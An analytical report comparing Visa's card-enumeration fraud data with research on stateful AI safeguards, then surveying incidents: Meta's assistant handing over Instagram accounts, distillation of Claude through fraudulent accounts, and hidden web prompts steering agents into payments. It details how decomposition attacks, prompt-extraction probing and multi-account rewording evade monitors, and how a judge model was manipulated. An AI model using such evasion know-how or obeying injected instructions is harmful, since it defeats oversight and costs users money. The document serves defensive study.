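In the first half of 2026, attempts rose by about a third from a year earlier while losses fell by about a fifth, so the loss per attempt fell by about 42%. If losses were still $1.1 billion a year before this drop, they would now be about $900 million a year, or around six cents for every $1,000 spent through Visa.

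The rise in blocked attempts is harder to interpret. A 200% increase means Visa blocked three times as many attempts, but the share it blocked could have risen from 5% to 15%, or from 30% to 90%. The growth in total attempts doesn't show how the share changed, because Visa measures that growth against a year earlier and the increase in blocks against the previous six months.

Visa attributes the lower losses in 2025 largely to the tens of millions of suspected frauds that its Risk Operations Center blocked. In the same year, the acquirer programme took effect and the fees for skipping tokens and authentication rose. Without a comparison group, nobody outside Visa can tell how much each measure contributed.

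Visa is also reporting on its own controls, and it sells fraud detection to banks and merchants. PYMNTS's *Visa Acquires BioCatch to Enhance Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that by December 2026 Visa had bought the fraud-detection company BioCatch to extend that business. The falls in losses may well be real, but independent researchers would need the underlying data to confirm them.

### Slower attacks and older cards

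Attackers have responded to faster detection partly by slowing down. Someone who makes five guesses a day at each of 10,000 merchants can make 1.5 million a month, while each merchant sees only 150. In its autumn 2025 report, Visa warned that velocity limits at individual merchants often miss such attacks, and that older defences were becoming obsolete faster than the industry could replace them. By May 2026, Visa was calling its results "clear evidence that network scale defenses are working". Both statements can be true, because a network can connect guesses that look unrelated to each merchant.

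Limits on guessing that fail to stop an attacker can still slow the attack and reduce how many cards the attacker finds in a month. If a network allowed ten guesses a day at each card's security code, trying all 1,000 codes would take 100 days.

Other criminals guess card details quickly but wait before using them. Visa examined card data recovered from BidenCash and B1ack's Stash, two online shops for stolen cards. It linked 85% to 93% of the accounts to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier. Visa believes criminals hold cards back until banks and cardholders have stopped watching for fraud.

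The typical delay may be shorter. Visa also says such shops release huge batches of card data to attract customers, and a shop might well choose its oldest stock for that. Waiting can also reduce the number of cards that still work. If cards last 60 months and attackers guess cards of all ages equally, about 20% expire during a 12-month wait. Issuers also have that year to replace any card Visa has flagged. Visa does not report how many of the recovered cards still worked, so it is unclear whether issuers did this.

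The delay also makes the recent fall in losses less reassuring. Some of the fraud in early 2026 presumably came from cards that attackers guessed in 2025 or earlier, and some cards guessed in 2026 may not lead to losses until 2027. Dividing this year's losses by this year's attempts could therefore make the defences look better than they are.

### From guessing cards to deceiving cardholders

Visa argues that stronger payment security is pushing criminals towards scams that trick the cardholder into approving a payment. The controls against enumeration do little to stop these scams, because the card details are correct and the real owner passes the identity check. In one version, criminals pose as a travel company and use details of a real booking to ask for another payment.

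Visa identified nearly $1 billion of scam activity from July to December 2025. It identified more than $1.4 billion in the next six months, an increase of 40%, according to The New Statesman's *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026). These totals depend partly on how hard Visa looks for scams, and it has a special team for this. MobileSyrup's *Visa says scams are becoming less frequent, but the impact is greater* (2026) adds that the number of scams is falling while their financial impact grows.

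The evidence that better card security caused this shift is weak. If criminals were giving up on enumeration, attempts should have fallen, but they rose by 35%. Criminals might be guessing more because each guess now earns less, or different groups might be doing the guessing and the scams. AI could also have increased scams regardless of what happened to enumeration. Visa's Michael Jabbara told American Banker that AI "has dramatically lowered the barrier to entry for fraud".

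Criminals can also steal card details instead of guessing them. In the first half of 2026, 56% of the compromised card details that Visa identified were linked to outside companies that provide payment services to many banks and merchants. Incidents at these companies rose by 62% from the previous six months. One break-in can supply card details from many merchants, and enumeration controls don't detect the theft because the criminals aren't guessing card details.

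## Tests of AI defences that remember earlier queries

A card network keeps a record of earlier payments, so it can connect guesses at card details that any one merchant would see as unrelated. Most AI safeguards are stateless, meaning they check each request on its own, so the 200th attempt at an improper refund looks much like the first. Stateful defences check each request together with earlier ones. Researchers first tested them on image classifiers and have since adapted them to language models.

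### Image classifiers

An image classifier is a model that labels pictures, for example so that a website can filter out banned ones. An attacker can often make it mislabel a picture by changing the pixels slightly. An attacker who sees only the labels has to find the right change by trial and error, sending thousands of near-copies of the same picture.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector for these near-copies. It stores each account's pictures for a limited time. When a new picture arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar ones from the same account and calculates their average distance from it. If the average is too small, the service closes the account. A neural network measures the distance, because a simple comparison of pixels misses copies that the attacker has rotated or shifted.

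Two well-known attacks always succeeded eventually, but they triggered many detections. One took about 14,700 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while the other took 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both rates are about one detection per 51 queries, which is close to the detector's maximum because it needs 50 earlier pictures to compare with.

Chen and colleagues measured the attacker's cost in detections because the attacker has to buy a new account after each one. At 26 cents per phone-verified account, the price used for the refund agent, the cheaper attack would cost about $75 in accounts. An attack that used more queries but was detected less often could well cost less.

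The researchers then tried to evade their own detector. They altered each picture before sending it, for example by changing its brightness, so that the queries looked less alike but usually got the same label. The attacks that still worked triggered at least 100 detections on average. Larger alterations made the answers less informative, so the attacker needed more queries, which gave the detector more chances to flag the attack.

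A better evasion could take fewer resources. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that OARS, an adaptive attack from 2023, still defeated a later refinement of this kind of similarity test. Similarity tests also miss attackers who practise on their own model and send the real service only the finished picture, because the service has no earlier queries from them to compare it with.

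Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. If that rate applied independently to every query, 63% of honest users who sent 1,000 pictures would lose their accounts. The true share might be lower, because a short history contains fewer similar pictures. It could also be higher, because real users often send several photographs of the same thing, whereas the researchers assumed that pictures arrive in random order.

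### Harmful tasks split into innocent questions

Attackers can avoid sending a language model near-copies of earlier queries. In a decomposition attack, they use a weak model without safeguards to split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. A stronger model with safeguards answers the questions, and the weak model combines the answers.

Brown and colleagues tested this attack on 50 multiple-choice biology questions. They chose questions that weak models usually got wrong and safety-trained models refused. The strong models that were willing to answer also all had to agree on the answer. Each attack could call the guarded model up to 12 times per question.

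| Guarded model | Correct when asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |

The weak model got roughly 30% right when it answered the smaller questions itself, so GPT-5 added about 20 percentage points. Decomposition did no better than the best jailbreak on the two Claude models, and its main advantage is that it is harder to notice.

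The researchers measured this with a stateless classifier. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it rated the harmful one as more suspicious 71% of the time for jailbreaks but only 60% for decomposition attacks. Guessing would score 50%. Training on examples of the same attacks raised the classifier's scores to 89% and 76%.

If a stateful defence has a model read only each user's most recent queries, an attacker can evade it by asking harmless questions until the revealing ones are no longer included. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious queries, however old, and had a model judge the user from those. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score for decomposition attacks rose from 71% to 86%.

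Padding had little effect on this defence, but the defence flagged many innocent users. At settings that caught 90% of attackers, only 13% to 19% of flagged users were attackers, so it flagged between four and seven innocent users for every attacker. The remaining 81% to 87% is the share of flagged users who were innocent, though the study lists it as a false positive rate, which would be the share of innocent users who were flagged. Attackers are probably rarer on a real service than in the test, which would make the ratio worse. A flag could justify an identity check or a human review, but hardly an automatic ban.

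The defence also assumes that an attacker uses only one account. Brown and colleagues argue that new accounts cost money and that switching between them may itself look suspicious. They also point to a real espionage campaign that split its work into innocent-looking requests, which Anthropic partly disrupted by banning the accounts involved.

### Repeated probing by one user

A system prompt is the hidden set of instructions that an operator gives its agent. A refund agent's prompt might list the conditions for approving a claim, which would tell an attacker what to say. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, describe AdvGuard, a defence against people who try to extract these instructions through many related questions. It works in three stages:

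1. A classifier scores each query on its own and blocks obvious attempts to obtain the instructions.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. It adds up the strength of the links in each connected group, and a statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals.
3. A neural network examines the pattern of links in those groups to distinguish probing from harmless repetition, such as a user revising an essay. If it finds probing, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

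The second and third stages need a group of at least 30 queries, and AdvGuard then checks the group after every ten new ones. In tests where one query in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones. On three sets of ordinary conversations mixed with attacks, the first stage alone caught 69% of attack queries, while the full system caught all of them.

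Nayan and colleagues also placed AdvGuard in front of four models and ran two attack programs that learn from the answers they receive. The programs recovered the exact system prompt 73% to 95% of the time without a defence, and at most 1% of the time with AdvGuard. But the researchers used the published versions of these programs, which were not designed to avoid sending similar queries. The test therefore resembles Chen and colleagues' first experiment more than their second.

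Suppose a similar monitor watched the refund agent and an attacker made 30 attempts. If each attempt had a one in 200 chance of working, the attacker would have a 14% chance of getting an improper refund. If each had a one in 20 chance, that would rise to 79%. Detection that needs a history of queries can limit the damage when the agent's error rate is low, but when it is high, the attacker will usually succeed before being detected.

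False positives would also matter more in practice. If one query in 1,000 were an attack, a 3.4% false positive rate would mean about 34 wrongly flagged queries for each attack. In many of the tests the rate was below 0.1%, which would mean at most about one. An operator would have to measure the rate on its own customers' conversations.

AdvGuard clears its records at intervals, for example every 24 hours. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that slow attackers could exploit this, but argue that such attackers must start again after each reset and still face the first stage. With a 24-hour reset, an attacker could send 29 related queries a day, about 200 a week, without ever forming a group large enough for AdvGuard to examine.

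A less patient attacker could use seven accounts on the same day. AdvGuard examines each session separately, and its designers did not intend it to stop attacks by cooperating accounts. They suggest that spreading queries over several identities, or systematically rewording them, increases the number of queries an attacker needs. Rewording may well do so, but splitting the same 200 queries among seven accounts requires only the extra accounts.

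### Comparing requests from different accounts

To catch attackers who spread their work across accounts, a service has to compare requests from different accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a team that included four researchers from the 2025 study built such an attack and then a monitor to detect it.

In one attack, a weaker model divided a security exercise into small jobs that looked like ordinary engineering work and gave each job to a separate GPT-5.2 agent, none of which saw the whole task. On a set of hard exercises, the weaker model solved none alone but solved 37% to 40% with the agents' help. A stateless monitor caught nearly all attacks that kept the small jobs within one conversation, but only about 20% of attacks that spread them across separate conversations.

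The new monitor first scores each request on its own, then clusters it with similar requests from any account. If a request is suspicious enough, or moderately suspicious requests build up in its cluster, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. About 99% of requests skip this step or pass through with little delay, so the monitor can work on live traffic.

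| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Stateless | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor's advantage is modest. In a stream of 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 harmless conversations. A large service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

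A campaign also counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. By then the attacker might already have most of the answers, or might get the refused one by asking again from another account. To stop the campaign, the service would also have to act on the other accounts in the cluster.

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They could see its suspicion scores and clusters, which a real attacker normally couldn't. They found that describing related jobs in different words could spread the jobs across several clusters and delay detection. The team responded by comparing each request with a set of related clusters instead of one.

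The testers also tried to manipulate the language model that makes the final decision, since it reads text that attackers have written. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions that used this method and missed the other 18%. Because the monitor is itself a stochastic defence, an attacker can retry against it.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same message under different user IDs. It flagged these more often as related activity built up across sessions, but a longer history within one conversation helped only up to a point. In effect, it learned from earlier examples to block variants of an attack, without retraining.

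Limits on attempts per target can't stop an attacker who sends one working message to many targets. A monitor that compares messages across all accounts could help, because it can detect a growing cluster of similar messages. The attacker then has to keep changing the message to avoid detection.

### When the service cannot link the accounts

Linkage is the ability to tell that requests from different accounts come from the same attacker. The clustering monitor links requests by their content, which works only if an attacker's requests resemble each other more than they resemble everyone else's. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask what any defence could achieve without that similarity.

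Suppose a harmful program needs three pieces of code, and ordinary developers also ask for each of them. Three new accounts each request a different piece. They might belong to three developers, or to one attacker who will combine the answers elsewhere. The service's records are the same in both cases, so any rule based on them must treat the two cases alike. Neither a better model nor a filter that reads the answers can solve this problem, because both work from the same records.

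Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal defender that records every request and the account that sent it, can identify exactly which piece each request would supply, and has unlimited computing power. The only information it lacks is who will combine the answers. If it cannot stop an attack without blocking too many honest users, no real defence with the same information can.

The analysis begins with an attacker who follows a fixed plan and makes one attempt at each piece. Suppose nine ordinary users ask for A, 20 for B and 50 for C, and the defender cannot tell the attacker's requests from theirs. The attacker needs all three pieces, so the defender only has to block one. Blocking all ten requests for A stops the attack and wrongly blocks nine users, fewer than blocking B or C would.

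A defender that can't afford nine wrongful blocks can block A only some of the time. If W is the average number of wrongful blocks it accepts, and D is the number it needs for full protection, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee is

1 − W/D.

Here D is 9. A 1% cap on wrongful blocks means that the defence can block only 0.79 of the 79 ordinary requests, so the attacker still succeeds 91% of the time. With several tasks to protect, D is the number of ordinary requests for each task's least requested piece, added up across the tasks.

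The defender does much better if honest users form recognisable groups. Suppose all the ordinary requests for A come from one company's long-standing account, while the attacker uses a new one. The defender can then block each account's first request for A. This stops the attacker and wrongly blocks the company only once.

In the researchers' own data, this rule stopped every attack while blocking only 0.80% of the ordinary requests for the same pieces, provided that all the requests for each piece came from one stable account. If every honest user arrived with a new account, stopping every attack required blocking 17.54% of the ordinary requests. To test cases between these extremes, Sun and colleagues grouped the honest users at random many times and allowed the defender to block 1% of their requests. The median attack success rate was 80%, but the range was wide, which suggests that a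 service should find out how its honest users are grouped before it invests in this kind of defence.

### What retries and feedback reveal

Retries weaken the defence even in the favourable case, partly because honest users retry too. To stop an attacker who makes R attempts at a piece, the defender has to block all of them. It must also block honest users who look the same, so each one it wrongly suspects can use up R blocks instead of one. Under a fixed cap on blocked requests, it can therefore intervene less often. With a 1% cap, the attack success rate in the favourable case rises from zero after one attempt to 37% after two and 92% after sixteen.

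These figures depend on how the operator counts wrongful blocks. If it counted one wrongful block per honest user, and only when all of that user's attempts failed, the number of retries would not change the limit. That measure may be fairer for customers who don't mind asking twice, but not for those who give up after one refusal.

The attacker also learns from each answer. An attacker can vary the wording or language of a request, the age of the account, and the timing. Let r₁ be the chance that the best combination gets the first piece past the defence, and so on for n pieces. If attempts are independent, the chance of getting every piece within R attempts each is

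[1 − (1 − r₁)^R] × [1 − (1 − r₂)^R] × … × [1 − (1 − r_n)^R].

If an attacker needs to get three pieces through and each attempt has a 50% chance, the attacker succeeds 12.5% of the time with one attempt per piece and 91% of the time with five. The success rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts per piece, R, grows, unless at least one piece never gets through. To block a piece every time, the defender would also have to refuse it to every honest user who looks like the attacker.

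The attacker can find the best combination without knowing how the defence works, by trying several and tracking which ones get through. Sun and colleagues simulated this with Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options with unknown odds, such as slot machines. The method picks each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best, given the results so far.

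The simulations covered 3,072 settings, in which the attacker saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each request. An attacker with a fixed strategy completed 47.2% of tasks in the median setting, while one that learned from the decisions completed 99.4%. An attacker who knew the true odds from the start completed 99.8%, so the learning attacker could get nearly all the information it needed from the allow-or-block decisions.

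The defender learns much less from the same decisions, because a block doesn't show whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user. Card companies eventually get some of this information when cardholders dispute fraudulent payments. A service that provides answers may never find out how they were used.

An operator can make its decisions less informative to attackers. Chen and colleagues suggested closing an account a random number of queries after detecting an attack, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the detection. This works less well when the attacker wants the answer itself, because receiving it shows that the request succeeded. A refund agent could answer every doubtful claim by saying that the refund is under review. The attacker would then have to wait to see whether the money arrived, but honest customers would have to wait too.

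### How real defences did on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues tested how close existing defences come to these limits. They began with 500 synthetic programming tasks, each with a forbidden purpose, and ran everything in a closed environment. They kept a task only if two commercial models refused it when it was requested whole, the attacker's own model could not do it alone, and the guarded service's answers to the separate requests combined into a working program.

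For the main tests, the researchers kept the 91 tasks with at least ten ordinary requests for every piece. These tasks needed 365 pieces in total, for which there were 11,393 ordinary requests. The researchers generated these requests with language models and checked that the answers supplied the right code. They also used a large collection of unrelated requests, mostly from real chatbot conversations.

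A defence was allowed to wrongly block at most 1% of ordinary requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated ordinary requests. The table shows the share of tasks the attacker completed with one attempt per piece, averaged over groups of related tasks.

| Defence | Tasks the attacker completed | Ordinary requests for the same pieces blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
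| Model that judges a summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Word-pattern classifier, current request only | 94.6% | 1.32% |
| Model that compares requests with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% |
| Running list of pieces already supplied | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Exact list of pieces, shared by all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |
| Exact list of pieces, separate for each account | 100% | 0% |
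| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The last three rows use information that no real service has. A defence that recognises every piece perfectly still fails if it keeps a separate list for each account, because the attacker uses a new account each time. If it keeps one list for all accounts, it treats unrelated developers as a single attacker and blocks more than a fifth of their requests. A service could avoid both problems only if it knew who would combine the answers.

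One test used 11 families of tasks that the defences had not seen before. When ordinary requests for the same pieces were most common, an attacker with one attempt per piece completed at least 99% of tasks against every defence within the caps. With two attempts, the attacker completed 100%. In another test, designed to favour the defences, the attacker completed 8.75% of tasks against the word-pattern classifier with one attempt per piece and 98.75% with two.

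The clustering monitor's failure seems to contradict Brown and colleagues' 2026 results, but the two tests differed. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary coding and chat sessions, most of which presumably had little to do with the attack. Sun and colleagues added honest users who wanted the same pieces as the attacker. They also used a much smaller model to make the final judgement, and its scores hardly varied. Their test is therefore good evidence that clustering similar requests cannot by itself separate an attacker from honest users with the same needs, though it is a poor measure of how well the original monitor works.

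The 1% cap is also stricter than it may sound, because it covers only the requests that are hardest to tell from an attack. If these made up one request in 1,000, blocking 17.54% of them would affect less than 0.02% of all traffic, compared with the 0.05% that Anthropic's screen for questions about dangerous weapons blocks. A service might accept this to prevent serious harm, although the only people affected would be those who need the answers. If the pieces of an attack were ordinary questions about refunds, the same policy would annoy a large share of customers.

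### What the proof assumes and the ways out

The proof applies to an attacker who can keep getting accounts that the service cannot link, and who can combine the answers where the service cannot observe it. It also assumes that honest users want the same pieces and make requests that look the same as the attacker's. The result that success approaches 100% assumes unlimited retries, each with the same odds as the first. Sun and colleagues do not know how often real traffic meets these conditions, since public data doesn't show who combines answers or which accounts belong together.

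Sun and colleagues list several ways around this problem that either give the service new information or limit what an attacker can do. The first is to get better at linking requests from the same person, for example through payment details, an account's reputation or a credential that proves someone is a distinct person without revealing their name. If the service can group all of an attacker's requests, it can withhold the final piece.

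The second is to make new identities and retries expensive. In the tests, the most successful strategy used a new account for every request. The 91 tasks needed four pieces each on average, so at 26 cents an account, one attempt at a whole task would cost about a dollar. At $13 an account it would cost $52, and every retry would add to the bill. Many attackers would then no longer find the attack worthwhile, though it would still be possible. This defence also puts off honest users who cannot pay or do not want to identify themselves.

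The third is to control how people use the answers. A service can restrict an agent's tools, run code only in a closed environment, or require authorisation for particular actions. These controls work better for agents that take actions than for chatbots that supply information, because an attacker can copy a chatbot's answers and combine them anywhere. A refund, however, has to reach a card or bank account, so the shop can check where the money is going even if it cannot tell who sent the messages.

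## Mass exploitation of deployed AI systems

In most laboratory tests, an attacker only has to get past the model and its filters. A deployed product should also have an authorisation check, which is ordinary software that confirms a user is allowed to do what the agent is about to do. If that check is missing, the attacker may succeed on the first try, so limiting attempts helps little.

### Instagram accounts taken over through Meta's support assistant

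In March 2026, Meta rolled out an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) advertised that the assistant could answer questions and also act for users, for example by resetting passwords and changing profile and privacy settings. Most of these actions worked only on Facebook at first, but the assistant also began helping some people in the US and Canada who could not log in to Instagram.

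Meta's recovery tool had no safe way to handle a new email address, which people who can't log in often need because they have lost the one they signed up with. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the tool sent password reset links to addresses that had no connection with the account. The recipient could choose a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone.

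Meta reported 20,225 affected people in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). It told Nebraska that its count of 37 people there was an upper bound, because some owners may have reset their own passwords. The total is presumably an upper bound too, so "up to 20,225" is more accurate than the "at least" 20,225 in The Decoder and this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*.

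The Maine listing dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31. Over those 44 days, the attackers took over an average of up to 460 accounts a day. Neither notice gives daily figures, and the takeovers may have been much less evenly spread, because Krebs on Security (2026) reports that word of the method began to spread on several Telegram channels on May 31. Meta reacted fairly quickly if most of the takeovers happened that weekend, but if they happened steadily over the six weeks, it missed hundreds a day.

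In its March announcement, Meta described an AI system that had stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. According to Krebs on Security, the Instagram attackers apparently made their connections seem to come from near the account owner's home, which would have hidden the new location.

The attackers wanted accounts to sell or use for publicity. They claimed the short usernames they had stolen were worth more than half a million dollars. Someone also posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force, although The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta disputed that the Obama account was hacked this way. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that victims said they could not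 reach a human for help.

Meta switched off the tool on the day it discovered the flaw and cancelled the reset links that the tool had sent. It required a security check for all potentially affected accounts and promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool.

It is unclear whether this ended the attack at once. Two days later, more users reported losing their accounts, and people on Telegram claimed that the method still worked. According to Android Authority, members of one channel alleged that Meta had only removed a button, and that attackers were now using scripts to reach the assistant. People selling stolen accounts had a motive to make such claims, and some of the users who lost access may have been locked out by Meta's new security check rather than by attackers.

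Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as vulnerable to persuasion and trickery as human support staff. That may be true, but Meta blamed a bug in separate code and wrote that the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". Persuasion doesn't change the result of a check that compares two email addresses.

Making the model refuse more impostors would have been a poor substitute for that check. Even if it had refused 99% of impostors' attempts, an attacker would have needed only about 100 attempts per account on average, which a script could easily make. Without the check, one attempt was apparently enough for any account that lacked two-factor authentication.

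The main cause was therefore missing authorisation, which the attackers turned into a mass attack by reusing the same method. A velocity limit on each Instagram account would have done almost nothing, because each account needed only one request. A limit on how many accounts one device or email address could recover might have slowed the attackers, but they could have obtained more addresses cheaply.

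### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

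| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Many of the requests looked harmless individually. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might send once. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

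Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly got access through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. These networks also spread their traffic between Anthropic's own service and outside cloud platforms, so no single company saw all of it. Card testers similarly spread their guesses over many merchants so that no single merchant sees them all.

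Retrying in the usual sense played little part, because Claude answered most of these requests normally. The harm came from the total number of answers, and Anthropic's controls on who could open accounts failed to prevent it. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. If an account cost 26 cents, the phone verification price used earlier, it would add only 0.04 cents to each exchange. Even a $13 account would add about two cents. For 26-cent accounts to add a cent per exchange, Anthropic would have to close each one after 26 exchanges, which would also cut off many honest customers.

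Detection would help more if it came early in a campaign. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but did not state how many of the 13 million exchanges had taken place by then. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Sun and colleagues' proof covers attackers whose accounts a service cannot connect, but the accounts in these campaigns could be connected in several ways. A more careful attacker could have used separate payment methods and irregular timing. Anthropic may therefore have found only the careless campaigns, which is weak evidence that it could catch the rest.

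This account comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models and used the announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. TechInformed reported that none of the three developers had responded publicly before its article was published. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins, which is hard to settle because distillation is common. Using fraudulent accounts is easier to condemn, if Anthropic identified them correctly.

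### Larger campaigns and other developers

Anthropic made a bigger accusation in June, in a letter to two US senators. It alleged that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. A Taiwanese report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), dates the campaign from April 22 to June 5.

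Those figures imply about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only 26 per account. A busy programmer could easily send that many requests in a day, so the accounts stood out only as a group, and a daily limit per account low enough to affect the campaign would also have affected ordinary customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises Anthropic's accusations that month against seven Chinese developers. One Alibaba operation accounted for 151 million exchanges, more than five times the June figure. Some of that increase may reflect better detection, and the two counts may overlap, but the bans had not ended distillation.

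The attackers also used stolen credit cards and API keys, the credentials that programs use to access a model. Attackers can find working cards through card testing, so weak payment controls at one company can help an attacker open accounts at another. With enough stolen cards, an attacker could also use a different one for each account, avoiding the shared payment methods that helped expose DeepSeek.

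OpenAI has also expressed serious concern about coordinated copying of its models, according to 台灣產經新聞網, and was working with Anthropic and Google to detect it through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The report also says that OpenAI and Google legally sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. A company's name is therefore not enough to distinguish customers from attackers.

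In a joint advisory in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese firms of copying abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. When a developer blocked one route, the firms' software switched automatically to another.

The advisory is useful support for Anthropic's claims, but it contains at least one error. It says that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet two of the models it lists, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have got only the dates wrong, but the error is a reason not to rely on every detail.

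The agencies recommend that developers watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make copying them less useful. Unlike a ban, this doesn't alert attackers that they need a new account. But the agencies also report that the firms check the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would probably not check, and might unknowingly rely on a worse answer.

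### Hidden instructions on live websites

Attackers have also used prompt injection outside the laboratory. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, covers two active campaigns that researchers at the security company Zscaler documented. Hidden instructions on malicious websites led AI agents to make unauthorised payments and to treat fake sites as genuine.

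These campaigns depend on reusing the same attack, since each agent that visits a malicious page gives the attacker another attempt for almost no extra work. At the success rates in Gray Swan's injection competition, if 10,000 agents read the page, the attack would succeed between 50 and 850 times, depending on the model. Real attackers may well have lower success rates, but a low rate is enough if many agents visit.

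A limit on attempts is hard to apply here because each agent may belong to a different user and read the page only once. Authorisation helps more, because if the agent's payment software asks the user to confirm any payment to a new recipient, the hidden instructions have to fool the user as well as the model. Some users will approve without looking, particularly if they get many requests.

The entry gives no number of victims, payments or failed attempts. It describes the harm, including financial losses, as real, but an AI system wrote the summary and the explanation for classifying the case as an incident. The entry is reasonable evidence that such websites exist, but much weaker evidence of how much money they have taken.

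### Using other people's AI as free computing

A company that puts a chatbot on its public website pays for every answer, including those unrelated to its business. In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, got its chatbot to write computer code. A few people doing this for fun cost a company very little, but a script that keeps sending the chatbot unrelated requests could cost it much more.

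In the *AMT-X* experiments, the model under attack cost about 4.6 cents per conversation. If a shop's chatbot cost the same, 100,000 unwanted conversations would cost the shop $4,600. A refusal still costs something because the model has to read the request and write a reply. If the chatbot refused nine in ten off-topic requests, a user could get an answer by asking about ten times, and the shop would also pay for the refusals.

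Limits on attempts should work better against this kind of misuse than against account theft, because each success is worth so little. Suppose the shop requires a phone-verified account, which costs 26 cents, and allows five conversations per account. Each conversation then costs the user 5.2 cents, more than the 4.6 cents it would cost to buy the same computing directly. But many shops let visitors chat without an account, and requiring one would put off some customers with genuine questions.

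Subscriptions create a similar problem, because a fixed monthly price is profitable only if most customers use much less than the maximum. The NSA, CISA and the FBI report that Chinese AI companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The agencies also report that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development and tried to trick the agent into believing it was a MiniMax product. These companies wanted the work itself as well as material for training their models.

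### What incident reports leave out

The public learned the size of the Instagram breach partly because Maine asks companies for the total number of people affected. Meta's letter to Nebraska gives only the number affected in that state, 37. Data breach laws produce such figures when attackers may have reached personal information, but a shop that wrongly pays 500 refunds may not have to report it to anyone. The shop might not even know, since an improper refund can look much like a proper one in its accounts. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about embarrassing losses.

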